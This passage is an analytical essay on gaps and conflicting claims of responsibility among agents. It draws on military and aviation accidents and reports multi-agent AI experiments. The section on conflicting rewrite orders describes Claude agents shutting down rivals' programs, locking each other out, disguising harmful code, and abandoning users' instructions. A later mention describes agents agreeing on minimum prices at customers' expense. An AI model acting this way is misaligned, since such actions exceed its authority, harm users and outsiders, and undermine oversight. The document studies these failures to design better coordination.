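Ground commanders had a similar complaint about the far side of the line. Doctrine allowed all fires there without clearance from other units. But Zook, in *The Fire Support Coordination Line*, found that the Army's VII Corps had to clear its own surface-to-surface fires there with the Air Force, so it treated a permissive line as a restrictive one. This gave the Army a reason to push the line outwards, because it could fire without asking on the near side, but Air Force pilots then had to ask for clearance over more ground.

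The services also disagreed about who should run the battle far behind the enemy's front. Laughbaum, who studied how they coordinated it, reports that the air commander ran it in 1991, using improvised procedures that the joint force commander had approved. Most Air Force accounts describe this as a success, apart from the Army's use of the line in the final days. The Army was thoroughly disappointed, because joint and Army doctrine gave the job to the ground commander.

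The dispute peaked during work on the joint manual on fire support, which the Army had led since 1988. The Army, backed by the Navy and the Marine Corps, wanted the land or naval commander to have primacy over all fires in his area of operations, including Air Force attacks unrelated to the ground battle. That area would extend well past the fire support coordination line, and the line was also moving outwards. Planners had once assumed it would be about 20 miles ahead of the troops, but by 1998 the Army was arguing for hundreds of kilometres.

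The Army's position has the usual advantage of unity of command. The Air Force objected that a land commander concentrates on the close battle and shouldn't choose targets and priorities for aircraft that serve the whole theatre. It also argued that control of an area should not replace the joint force commander's authority. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that 148 Americans died in battle, compared with a forecast of 7,000 for a traditional campaign. This is some evidence for starting a war with an air campaign, but little evidence about who should control the ground just beyond the Army's guns.

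Either service's proposal could have closed the strip. The Army wanted the owner of the ground to control the aircraft, which would tie scarce aircraft to one commander's priorities. The Air Force wanted those who controlled the aircraft to have more authority over the ground, which would reduce a commander's say over what happens in front of his own troops. The Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted the manual in May 1998 with a compromise that let the joint force commander designate others to carry out missions of theatre-wide importance inside land and naval areas. Within days, the services disagreed about what the compromise meant. The 2019 edition keeps a similar arrangement.

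Software agents can reach the same position, though this is an inference. Suppose the security agent is responsible for renewing the order server's encryption certificate, but only the reliability agent has the password for the certificate issuer. Aircraft are scarce, but passwords are easy to copy, so it will usually be easier to give the responsible agent the password than to reassign the task. But each copy widens an agent's permissions.

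### Two fleets with no common superior

In October 1944, two American fleets supported the landing on the island of Leyte in the Philippines. Vice Admiral Thomas Kinkaid, whose Seventh Fleet protected the transports and supported the troops ashore, reported to General Douglas MacArthur. Admiral William Halsey, whose Third Fleet had the large aircraft carriers, reported to Admiral Chester Nimitz. No commander in the Pacific had authority over both fleets.

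A Japanese force could approach Leyte Gulf from the south through Surigao Strait or from the north through San Bernardino Strait. The plan gave Kinkaid the southern approach, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Calmness, Courage, and Efficiency*. Halsey was to cover the landings, but the command's *The Battle of Leyte Gulf in Detail* explains that his orders also allowed him to pursue major parts of the Japanese fleet if he had the chance.

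On 24 October, American aircraft found a Japanese force of battleships under Vice Admiral Takeo Kurita heading for San Bernardino Strait. Halsey made a contingency plan to block the strait with Task Force 34, which would consist of four battleships, five cruisers and 14 destroyers. He wrote in a message that this force "will be formed". He did not address the message to Kinkaid, but Kinkaid's fleet intercepted it. Kinkaid took it to mean that the task force would guard the strait, and Nimitz and staff in the White House map room made the same mistake. At 5.10 in the afternoon Halsey clarified by voice radio that the force would form "when directed", but the Seventh Fleet did not hear him.

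Kurita had turned back at about four o'clock after heavy air attacks, and exaggerated reports from American pilots helped convince Halsey that Kurita was beaten. Scouts then found Japanese carriers to the north. They were a decoy, and Halsey set off after them with his carriers and all six of his fast battleships. At 5.15, five minutes after the clarification, Kurita had turned again towards the strait, which nobody was guarding.

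Several people noticed the danger that night. Scout aircraft reported that Kurita was heading for the strait and that the strait's navigation lights were on. Captain Arleigh Burke urged the commander of the carrier force to warn Halsey, but the commander assumed that Halsey already had the report. Halsey's intelligence officer wanted to wake him, but the chief of staff talked the officer out of it. A flying boat from Kinkaid's fleet checked the strait as a precaution but missed Kurita's ships. The next morning, Kurita's ships attacked a group of Kinkaid's small escort carriers. The Japanese lost the wider battle, though Kurita came close to the landing force he had been sent to destroy.

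MacArthur had ordered that all messages from the Seventh Fleet go up his own chain of command before they went to Nimitz or Halsey. At some key points, Halsey and Kinkaid each knew what the other was doing only because he had intercepted the other's messages. Halsey assumed that Kinkaid's six older battleships could deal with Kurita. He did not know how much ammunition they had used in a battle in the southern strait that night. Historians still dispute how short the ships were.

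A commander above both fleets could have assigned the strait to one of them by name. But having such a commander might not have been enough, because Nimitz, Halsey's own superior, misread the message too. A superior can close a gap only if he knows it exists, and everyone who misread the message had a reason to think the strait was covered. The strait also had to be assigned before Halsey went north, because according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the task force would have arrived too late even if Halsey had formed it as soon as scouts reported Kurita's return.

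By inference, a company should be wary of agents that announce their intentions in a shared log. Another agent could read "the backup will be tested" as a promise, a plan or a report of work in progress. An entry that gives the owner, the task and the start time is less likely to be misread. When a company's agents deal with a supplier's agents, there may be nobody with authority over both, so the two companies have to agree beforehand who does what.

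### A crew in which everyone had a part

After the Gulf War, an international coalition patrolled a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters there and killed all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) cites an Air Force official who counted more than 130 mistakes behind the accident.

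An American radar aircraft was flying nearby, and its crew's duties included telling pilots who else was in the zone. One controller handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and another handled those inside it. A surveillance officer's team dealt with aircraft that did not belong to the operation. A senior director supervised the controllers, and a mission crew commander supervised everyone. The radar aircraft also carried an officer called the airborne command element, who represented the air commander and could order fighters to stop an attack. These assignments were supposed to give every aircraft a controller at all times.

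In practice, the crews did not hand over helicopters at the border of the zone. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, suggest that handing them over twice had come to seem inefficient, because the helicopters usually stayed close to the border and left soon. That day they flew deep into the zone. The controller still responsible for them thought they were near the border, and the controller for the zone did not know about them. The helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft outside the zone, so their pilots could not hear the fighters. An official exception let the helicopters enter before fighters had searched the area, but nobody had told the fighter pilots.

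The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown aircraft to the radar crew. The first time, the crew replied that it had no radar contact at that position. The second time, a controller confirmed a contact but did not mention that it might be friendly. The president of the accident board, whose opinion GAO reprinted, noted that four members of the crew had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft near that position. He found no evidence that any of them had noticed it. The controllers did not clearly understand their individual responsibilities towards the helicopters and shared the view that helicopter flights were not an integral part of the operation.

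Leveson and colleagues trace much of this to boundary areas and overlaps, where two controllers are each partly responsible for the same thing. After the accident, the surveillance crew said they were responsible only for the area south of the 36th parallel, the southern edge of the zone. The other controllers said surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere, and Air Force regulations supported this. By each group's account, the other was responsible for unknown aircraft in the zone.

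People were equally confused about who could decide to fire. The rules gave that decision to the airborne command element, but some pilots believed they could decide for themselves when a threat was imminent. Even the air commander testified that the airborne command element had no authority over such encounters. GAO found that this was wrong and that the officer in that role could have stopped the attack. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored the same kind of order. Their superiors had reminded them to report to the airborne command element, but the pilots who shot down the helicopters did not.

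Snook, an Army officer, explains the accident partly by "practical drift", "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Leaving the helicopters with one controller saved effort every day and did no visible harm until they flew further than usual. Leveson and colleagues describe a similar drift but add that nobody had ever written a hand-over procedure for helicopters, so the crews were adapting rules meant for other aircraft as best they could.

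They also disagree with Snook about why the hand-over did not happen that day. Snook attributes it to a broken computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers, but they reply that crews normally skipped the hand-over even when the controllers sat side by side. If so, repairing the terminal would not have closed the gap.

An Air Force task force took a narrower view, concluding that the accident did not indicate a larger problem in the service. It blamed individual failures by the radar crew, who had not provided an accurate picture, and the pilots, who had misidentified their target. Both failures occurred, but they don't explain why several trained people made the same omission at once. Holding individuals accountable also proved difficult. The military investigated 14 officers but court-martialed only the senior director. He argued that he was not responsible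 because his screen had not identified the helicopters as friendly, and the court acquitted him.

The Air Force had put extra people on the aircraft to help the new crew on its first flight. During the accident, one was taking a break in the galley, and another had gone to the rest area to read and sleep.

### The arithmetic of a shared duty

A company might tell five agents that any of them may restart a crashed server. Suppose each agent acts independently with probability p. For n agents, the chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that exactly one acts is np(1 − p)^(n − 1). Otherwise, at least two act and may interfere with each other.

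With five agents and p = 0.4, nobody acts in 0.6^5 = 8 percent of cases. Exactly one acts in 5 × 0.4 × 0.6^4 = 26 percent, and two or more act in the remaining 66 percent. The company could encourage its agents to be bolder or more cautious, but this mostly exchanges one kind of failure for the other:

| Chance that each of five agents acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
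| 0.1 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 26% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 1% | 8% | 91% |

If each of n agents acts independently with probability p, the chance that exactly one acts is np(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is highest when p = 1/n. That maximum is 41 percent for five agents and 37 percent for 45. At that same p, there is a 36 percent chance that none of the 45 acts. A single named owner who does the job 95 percent of the time is far more reliable.

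Real agents are unlikely to decide independently. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice. If five copies each acted with probability p = 0.4 and always made the same choice, none would act 60 percent of the time and all five would act the other 40 percent. People influence each other too. If each of the four members of the radar crew had independently had a 50 percent chance of speaking up, all four would have stayed silent only 6 percent of the time. Their silence more likely had a common cause, such as the belief that the helicopters were not really part of the operation.

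How much a company should worry about duplicated work depends on the task. If five people warn a pilot that he is aiming at a friendly helicopter, the extra four warnings do no harm, so everyone who can warn him should have a duty to do so. But customers may lose their orders each time an agent restarts the order server, so tasks like that need one owner, and the other agents need to know who it is.

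### Default owners

No list of duties is complete, so somebody has to own whatever it leaves out. American military doctrine assigns the ground between separate areas to the higher headquarters. A company could likewise name a default owner for every action whose O(a) would otherwise be empty. The backups would then have had an owner from the start, even though nobody had thought of them.

The rule depends on a higher headquarters that is close enough to act. The forces at Leyte had none in the Pacific. In northern Iraq, the task force commander was above both the helicopters and the fighters, but he believed they were already coordinating. According to Leveson and colleagues, he often travelled on the helicopters and thought the radar crews were tracking them well. He also flew F-16s, and he saw the helicopters' flight schedules at that squadron's briefings and assumed every squadron received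 them. But the head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15 squadron, which did not fly low-level missions, had no copy.

A default owner therefore needs a way to learn about unclaimed work. For instance, the company could send the person on call any alert that no agent claims within ten minutes. Without a rule like this, the default owner would not learn about the backups until the company needed them.

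Naming an owner in an agent's instructions may also have little effect. In another of Anthropic's experiments, swarms of up to 80 agents each spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 requests to merge code into the shared project but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them instead of reconciling them. Some swarms' instructions made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference to the games, which were bad under every set of instructions. Newer models merged most of their changes, although with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview this was mainly because the agents stayed out of each other's files.

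Cursor had more success with its main planner, perhaps because that planner also created the workers' tasks and received their reports. The two projects differed in too many other ways to be sure.

### Finding gaps before they matter

A company can also search for gaps directly. It can list the tasks that each system needs and record who is authorised to do each one, who is able to, and when somebody last did it. For the order server, such an audit might look like this:

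| Task | Authorised | Able | Last done | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the latest backup | Nobody | Reliability | March | No owner |
| Renew the encryption certificate | Security | Reliability | Last year | The owner lacks the password |
| Delete old logs before the disk fills up | Reliability, cost | Reliability, cost | Never | Each agent leaves it to the other |
| Follow up payments that the bank's agent has dropped | Reliability, the bank's agent | Reliability, the bank's agent | Never | Nobody is above both companies |

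A program could find the problems with the backup and the certificate by checking whether O(a) and C(a) have a member in common. The logs and the dropped payments would pass that check because two agents are authorised and able to handle them, so those gaps show up only in the record of what happened.

Another easy check is to ask each agent separately who handles a given task, then compare the answers. If asked before the 1994 accident, the surveillance crew and the controllers would probably have given the same conflicting answers about unknown aircraft that they later gave the investigators. A drill is more reliable, since an agent can give the right answer and then do nothing. The company could deliberately break a spare copy of the backup and see whether anyone responds.

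Reorganisations deserve their own audit. After the operation in northern Iraq changed in September 1991, its leaders abolished the post that coordinated the Army's helicopter headquarters with the air component. Leveson and colleagues found that the leaders neither replaced the post nor updated the operations plan. By the time of the accident, nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. A company can make the same mistake by deleting a retired agent's account without first listing the agent's tasks.

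One audit is unlikely to find everything. GAO reports that a team assessed the operation within two months of the accident and made more than 40 recommendations. A second team visited in October 1995 and made another 166. Both reports are classified, so many of these recommendations may have had nothing to do with gaps, but the second team evidently still found many problems.

### Handing over and timing out

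A task can get lost when one agent hands it to another. If the old owner gives up the task as soon as it sends the handoff message, and that message is lost, nobody owns the task. The safest rule for most tasks is therefore that the old owner keeps the task until the new one has accepted it. If the acceptance is lost, both agents will briefly treat the task as theirs. For a duty such as watching a strait, having two owners is clearly better than having none. For a task that changes data, a fencing token (the rising number that lets a file store reject outdated holders) can make the overlap safe.

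A hand-over also has to be easy, or people will stop doing it. The radar crews skipped theirs because it seemed like too much work for a short flight. Software can transfer a task automatically as soon as some condition is met. A radar system, for example, could in principle have moved each helicopter to the other controller when it crossed the border.

The accident in Iraq also involved a bad timeout. The helicopters' symbol was floating on the radar screens, unattached to any track, and the surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about it. The senior director did not respond, and after 60 seconds the arrow disappeared with the problem unresolved. If the timeout had sent the question to the mission crew commander instead, someone else would have had a chance to answer it.

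Leases, the expiring claims that coding agents can use on files and tasks, have a similar weakness. When a lease expires, other agents may take over the work, but none has to. An expired lease on unfinished work should therefore go to a named second agent. Suppose the reliability agent must test the backups by two in the morning. If there is no result by three, a second agent takes over, and if there is still no result by four, the system wakes a person. If each agent does the job 95 percent of the time and they fail independently, the system wakes the person on 0.25 percent of nights (0.05 × 0.05), or about once a year.

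The waiting periods must add up to less than the time before harm occurs. This arrangement works for backups because a two-hour delay hardly matters. It would not have helped the helicopters if each step had taken even a minute or two, because the F-15 pilots acted faster than their controllers could respond. When time is that short, a more sensible default is that nobody may act until the owner answers. The rules in northern Iraq already required this, and officials told GAO that they had written them to slow such encounters down.

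### Fixed sectors and a free search

Zones of fire close gaps by making one ship or unit responsible for everything that appears in its sector. Anthropic's August 2026 search for security flaws allows a rough test of fixed sectors. It compared agents assigned to sections of code with a swarm of 45 agents that chose where to look. The swarm's agents all had the same instructions to find flaws in 15 projects, and they reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

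With Mythos Preview, the assigned agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and the swarm found 266 using 27 million. The swarm found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so with 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 64, three times as many as the assigned agents.

Most of that advantage came from where the swarm looked. About half of the flaws it found were in the core directories given to the assigned agents. Counting only those, it would have found about 32 on the smaller budget, compared with 21 for the assigned agents. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable inside those directories, so assigning sectors did little harm to the search there. The assigned agents missed flaws in the places that nobody had assigned, and with a better map they might have found many of them.

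The swarm also left gaps, missing nine flaws that the assigned agents found even though it had four times their budget. Agents that choose where to look tend to go where flaws are easiest to find, and no agent is responsible for checking the rest.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both searches missed, by a method that biologists use to count animals. The swarm found 12 of the assigned agents' 21 flaws, or 57 percent. It found about 133 flaws in the core directories, so if that was also 57 percent of the flaws there, the total is about 133/0.57 = 233. The two searches together found 142, which leaves about 90 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because some flaws are easier to find than others and both searches would tend to find the easy ones. A company could use the same method to audit other kinds of work, provided that its two searches are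 independent.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of fixed sectors, because the swarm could also communicate. The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but agents with assigned sectors might have done the same if they had shared a forum. The model also matters, since a swarm running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

For a search like this, it seems best to assign sectors to some agents, so that no part goes unexamined, and to let others roam. For the order server, roaming agents could look for untested backups and expiring certificates, as long as they only read and report. If they also made repairs, they would soon conflict with the agents already assigned to make them.

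## Deciding between agents with conflicting claims to act

If nobody has decided which of several agents prevails, they may fight over it. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python program. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript) and did not mention the other two copies. The orders conflicted because only one version could replace the original. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, for four hours each time.

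With every model, the agents quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of accounts and disguised harmful code. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent took away the others' access, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if every agent agreed to a resolution, such as standing down, and the remaining runs never settled.

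With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a post by Hyrax, a company that sells checks on agents' code, reports that force settled 61 percent of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 60 percent with Opus 4.6. The remaining runs, about 40 percent, ended in passivity or a truce, or stayed unsettled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

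The 98 percent looks better than it is, because it includes runs in which one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and made peace. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access. It noted that this might harm "real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would make the program unusable. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

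The truces also differed in what they settled. In many, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a tournament to compare the program's performance in each language. The Rust agent proposed a contest that it expected to win, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measures that favoured it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

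*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that Anthropic created the conflict by assigning contradictory tasks and giving the agents full administrator rights. A company therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often its own agents will clash. They are better evidence of how agents behave when they clash and have no rule for deciding which one prevails.

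### Seven ways to decide

| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence fixed in advance | One rule that every party knows and follows | The parties learned different rules, or the rule ignores what is at stake |
| First claim | A trusted record of who came first | The fastest agent wins, however weak its reason |
| Common superior | Someone above all the parties with the facts, the time and the power to enforce a decision | The superior is absent, overloaded or misinformed |
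| Negotiation | Time, and something to trade | Talks stall, or the parties agree at the expense of someone absent |
| Mediation | A go-between whom all the parties accept | The go-between favours one side, or can't get either side to move |
| Random tie-break | A draw that no party controls | The costly option wins as often as the cheap one |
| Holding until resolved | A safe state to wait in, and someone who will end the wait | Waiting does the harm, or never ends |

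A company can combine these methods, for example by letting agents negotiate for ten minutes and then applying a fixed rule.

### Two authorities over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects approaching aircraft and, if a collision is close, commands the pilots to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, reconstructed the last minute:

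| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev is already starting down, and the Boeing follows about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
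| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not take it in |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot had no official function on that flight, and nobody acted on his objection.

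Either source alone would have saved both aircraft, although the BFU found that the controller's instruction came too late to keep them the required distance apart.

The two crews had different rules. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, the Boeing's airline trained its crews to follow TCAS at once, even against the controller. The international rules did not settle the matter, since one document let pilots use their best judgement in a traffic conflict. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller has priority. The designers meant that TCAS is a last line of defence and overrides the controller.

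Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS regardless of what a controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted stronger rules to this effect in March 2003, which applied from 27 November that year.

There are good reasons to rank TCAS above the controller. TCAS issues a command only when the controller's efforts to keep aircraft apart have failed or are about to. It also coordinates both aircraft, so a pilot who disobeys it spoils the other pilot's escape as well as his own. The controller had less information than TCAS about what the aircraft were doing. He was not automatically notified of the commands, and his radar screen could not have shown him the Boeing's descent until 21:35:12. This suggests that a company should give precedence to the agent with the most current information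 about the danger, even if another agent is more senior or more capable.

A single clear rule still fails if people don't follow it. The same thing had nearly happened in Japan in January 2001, when a controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him despite a TCAS command to climb, while the other aircraft descended on its own TCAS command. An abrupt manoeuvre by the 747 avoided a collision but seriously injured nine people. In June 2011, more than seven years after the new rules took effect, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions.

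TCAS could reverse its commands if a pilot did the opposite of what it advised, but it did not do so at Überlingen. One condition for a reversal was that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending together, so they never met the conditions. A new version in 2008 allowed reversals in more of these cases.

Disobedience is easier to prevent in software agents. If the company ranks the security agent above the reliability agent during an intrusion, a reference monitor can block the reliability agent's request to reconnect the server. The monitor would enforce a bad ranking just as reliably, so the company should test the ranking on past incidents first.

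### A superior with too much to do

The controller in Zurich was a common superior, because both aircraft were under his control. The BFU concluded that one simple, timely instruction would have resolved the conflict. But he was handling all of Zurich's airspace alone while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He had to work at two adjacent workstations because a delayed airliner was approaching another airport. Maintenance had also disabled the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision.

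A controller at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre received an alert about two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich, but couldn't get through. The FAA notes that he could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency. But the regulations required him to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside his own area. Exclusive authority is dangerous when nobody can reach the person who holds it, so it would help to let outsiders issue warnings even where they may not give orders.

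A company could easily overload its arbiter in the same way. If 100 agents each refer one conflict a day to the same person, and each conflict takes ten minutes to settle, that person needs almost 17 hours a day. The arbiter should therefore receive only the conflicts that a rule can't settle.

An AI agent could take on some of this work, but it needs powers as well as a title. *The Agents Called a Truce* offers an explanation of why appointing a "CEO" did little in Anthropic's game-building swarms. The agent's role existed only in the text of a prompt. It could not cancel work, control budgets, or refer unclear cases to a human, and it had no authoritative list of tasks. An arbiter that can revoke a lease or block an action does not depend on other agents respecting its role.

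### First claims and random draws

The easiest rule to run is first claim, which gives a task to the first agent that claims it. This worked in Anthropic's compiler project while there were plenty of other tasks. It is less useful when two agents have contradictory orders about the same thing, because the losing agent can't switch to something else without abandoning its order.

Giving priority to the first claim also rewards speed. If the reliability agent is holding the order server for a routine update when an intruder appears, the security agent has to wait. And if agents learn that the first to act prevails, they have a reason to act before thinking, or to flood a queue with requests, as agents did in one of Anthropic's other experiments.

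A random draw gives faster agents no advantage and ends the dispute immediately. However, it needs a source of randomness that no party controls, and it ignores how much each side would lose by giving way. Suppose giving way would cost one agent's user $10 and the other's $1,000. A coin toss would cost $505 on average, while anyone who knew both figures could keep the cost to $10 by having the first agent give way. Random draws therefore make most sense when the costs are nearly equal or unknown, or as a last resort when other methods have failed.

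### Naming a winner without negotiating

Agents that share the same information might agree on whose claim wins without exchanging any messages. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested this with simulated robots on 100 maps. Each map was a 20-by-20 grid with two to six robots, the same number of goals, and some obstacles. Every robot had to reach a different goal, and the team's score was the number of steps until the last robot arrived.

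Each robot's language model ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged these rankings once. If several robots wanted the same goal, each separately named the robot that should have it. They all saw the same distances and payoffs, and knew that the others were copies of the same model making the same choice. If they all named the same robot, it took the goal and the others moved on to their next choices. If not, they waited one step and tried again with the candidates listed in reverse order. If they disagreed again, the robot was chosen by random draw.

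The baseline was a fixed rule that always favours the robot with the lowest number. The paper gives an example in which this rule slows the team down. Robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while Robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Under the fixed rule, Robot 1 takes G, and the team finishes when Robot 2 reaches H after 8 steps. If Robot 1 gives way and takes H, the team finishes in 5 steps.

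Seven small open models each ran every map five times, which produced 8,511 conflicts. About 82 percent of them involved only two robots.

| Model | Agreed at the first attempt | Needed a random draw | Average steps, fixed rule | Average steps, robots choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.3% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
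| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 0.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 0.6% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 9.3% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 16.3% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The best possible assignment of goals would have taken 13.17 steps on average. Compared with the fixed rule, letting the robots choose reduced the average number of steps for every model and cut the number of runs in which the team failed to finish from 37 to 9. The averages exclude those failed runs. However, Llama 3.2 3B found the best possible result in fewer runs when the robots chose (135) than under the fixed rule (145).

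Two robots that each named a winner at random would agree half the time, so 60.6 percent agreement is poor. High agreement does not guarantee a good outcome. Qwen's robots agreed almost as often as Gemma's, but their initial rankings conflicted more than twice as often, and they took longer to finish.

The fixed rule was a weak baseline because it ignored the distances. The robots had every distance and the payoff of each unanimous choice. A short program with the same information could have picked the best winner every time, and two copies would always pick the same one. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test such a program. Their result is more encouraging for conflicts that are hard to reduce to numbers, provided that the robots would also agree in those.

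The robots also shared the goal of having the whole team finish early. The security and reliability agents have different goals, see different evidence, and may run on different models, so each could sincerely name itself as the one to act. For them, the most reusable part of the study is the limit of two attempts followed by a draw, which ensures that every conflict ends.

### Negotiation, mediation and a formula

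Agents with opposed goals can try to bargain. In the power-grid study *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (April 2026), two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to agree on settings for diesel generators and batteries. The cost agent aimed to run the generators and discharge the batteries because grid power was expensive at that hour. The resilience agent aimed to save diesel and charge the batteries. Neither had to reveal its objective to the other.

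The study compared three methods over 20 trials each. In negotiation, the agents exchanged offers directly. In mediation, a third agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises. In the procedural method, a program took a weighted average of the proposals and sent it back for another round, giving more weight to agents that had moved towards the previous average. The score for each agent runs from 0 for its worst possible result to 1 for its best:

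| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Simple midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Negotiation gave both agents more than the procedure did, but its results varied more between trials. The paper concludes that adding structure makes outcomes more consistent and fairer but less efficient. The averages don't show the gain in fairness. The gap between the two agents' averages is 0.07 under both negotiation and the procedure, and 0.12 under mediation. Lopsided results in individual trials can cancel out in an average, so the conclusion about fairness may still be right. But 20 trials of one conflict at one hour of the day are a narrow basis for a general rule.

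The paper follows one trial of each method round by round. In these trials, negotiation took 5 rounds and mediation took 9. The procedure reached its limit of 10 rounds without agreement. The resilience agent had gradually cut the flexibility it offered from 0.3 to 0.02, because it would not let the batteries switch from charging to discharging. The program then imposed its last weighted average. A default like this stops one agent from blocking a decision, but an agent that likes the default has no reason to compromise.

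The weights can also reward exaggeration. An agent's weight is the distance of its opening proposal from the latest average, divided by the distance of its current proposal from that average. Suppose agent A wants a setting of 0 and agent B wants 10. If both open honestly, the first average is 5. If B opens with 20 instead, the first average is 10. A then moves from 0 to 1, and B from 20 to 12. B's distance from the average has shrunk from 10 to 2, so its weight is 5, while A's has shrunk from 10 to 9, so its weight is about 1.1. The new average is (5 × 12 + 1.1 × 1)/6.1, or about 10, the setting B wanted. The study prevented this by instructing each agent to open with its true best settings, as calculated by a tool, but a company whose agents work for different owners couldn't count on them to open honestly.

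The agents could settle on a battery setting between the two they want, but they can't do the same with the order server, which is either on the network or off it. Negotiation can still help if they find an option that neither had proposed, such as letting the server accept customer orders while a filter blocks all its other traffic. But they could also reach a bargain that suits them both and harms someone outside the negotiation, as agents did in another Anthropic experiment when they agreed on minimum prices at their customers' expense.

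### When holding beats acting

Suppose the security agent suspects an intruder and has taken the order server off the network, but the reliability agent wants to reconnect it. They can't agree, so the server must either be reconnected now or stay offline until a person decides. Let p be the chance that the intruder is real. If the server is reconnected while an intruder is active, the company loses L dollars. Each minute offline costs c dollars in lost orders, and the person needs T minutes to decide.

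Reconnecting the server at once has an expected cost of pL. Holding it until a person decides costs cT, if the person decides correctly. Both figures leave out the cost of rebuilding a server that has a real intruder, because it is the same either way. Holding is therefore better when cT is less than pL. Arrol's comparison for counterfire has the same form.

With c = $200 and L = $300,000, the expected costs are:

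| Chance that the intruder is real | Reconnect now | Hold for 30 minutes | Hold for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3,000 | $6,000 | $96,000 |
| 10% | $30,000 | $6,000 | $96,000 |
| 50% | $150,000 | $6,000 | $96,000 |

If someone can answer within half an hour, holding is better than reconnecting whenever the chance of a real intruder exceeds 2 percent. If everyone is asleep and the answer takes eight hours, the threshold rises to 32 percent. The arbiter's speed can therefore matter as much as the strength of the evidence. At a 10 percent chance of an intruder, a company with nobody on call does best to reconnect, at an expected cost of $30,000. A company with someone on call can hold for $6,000, so having that person available saves an expected $24,000 in each such incident.

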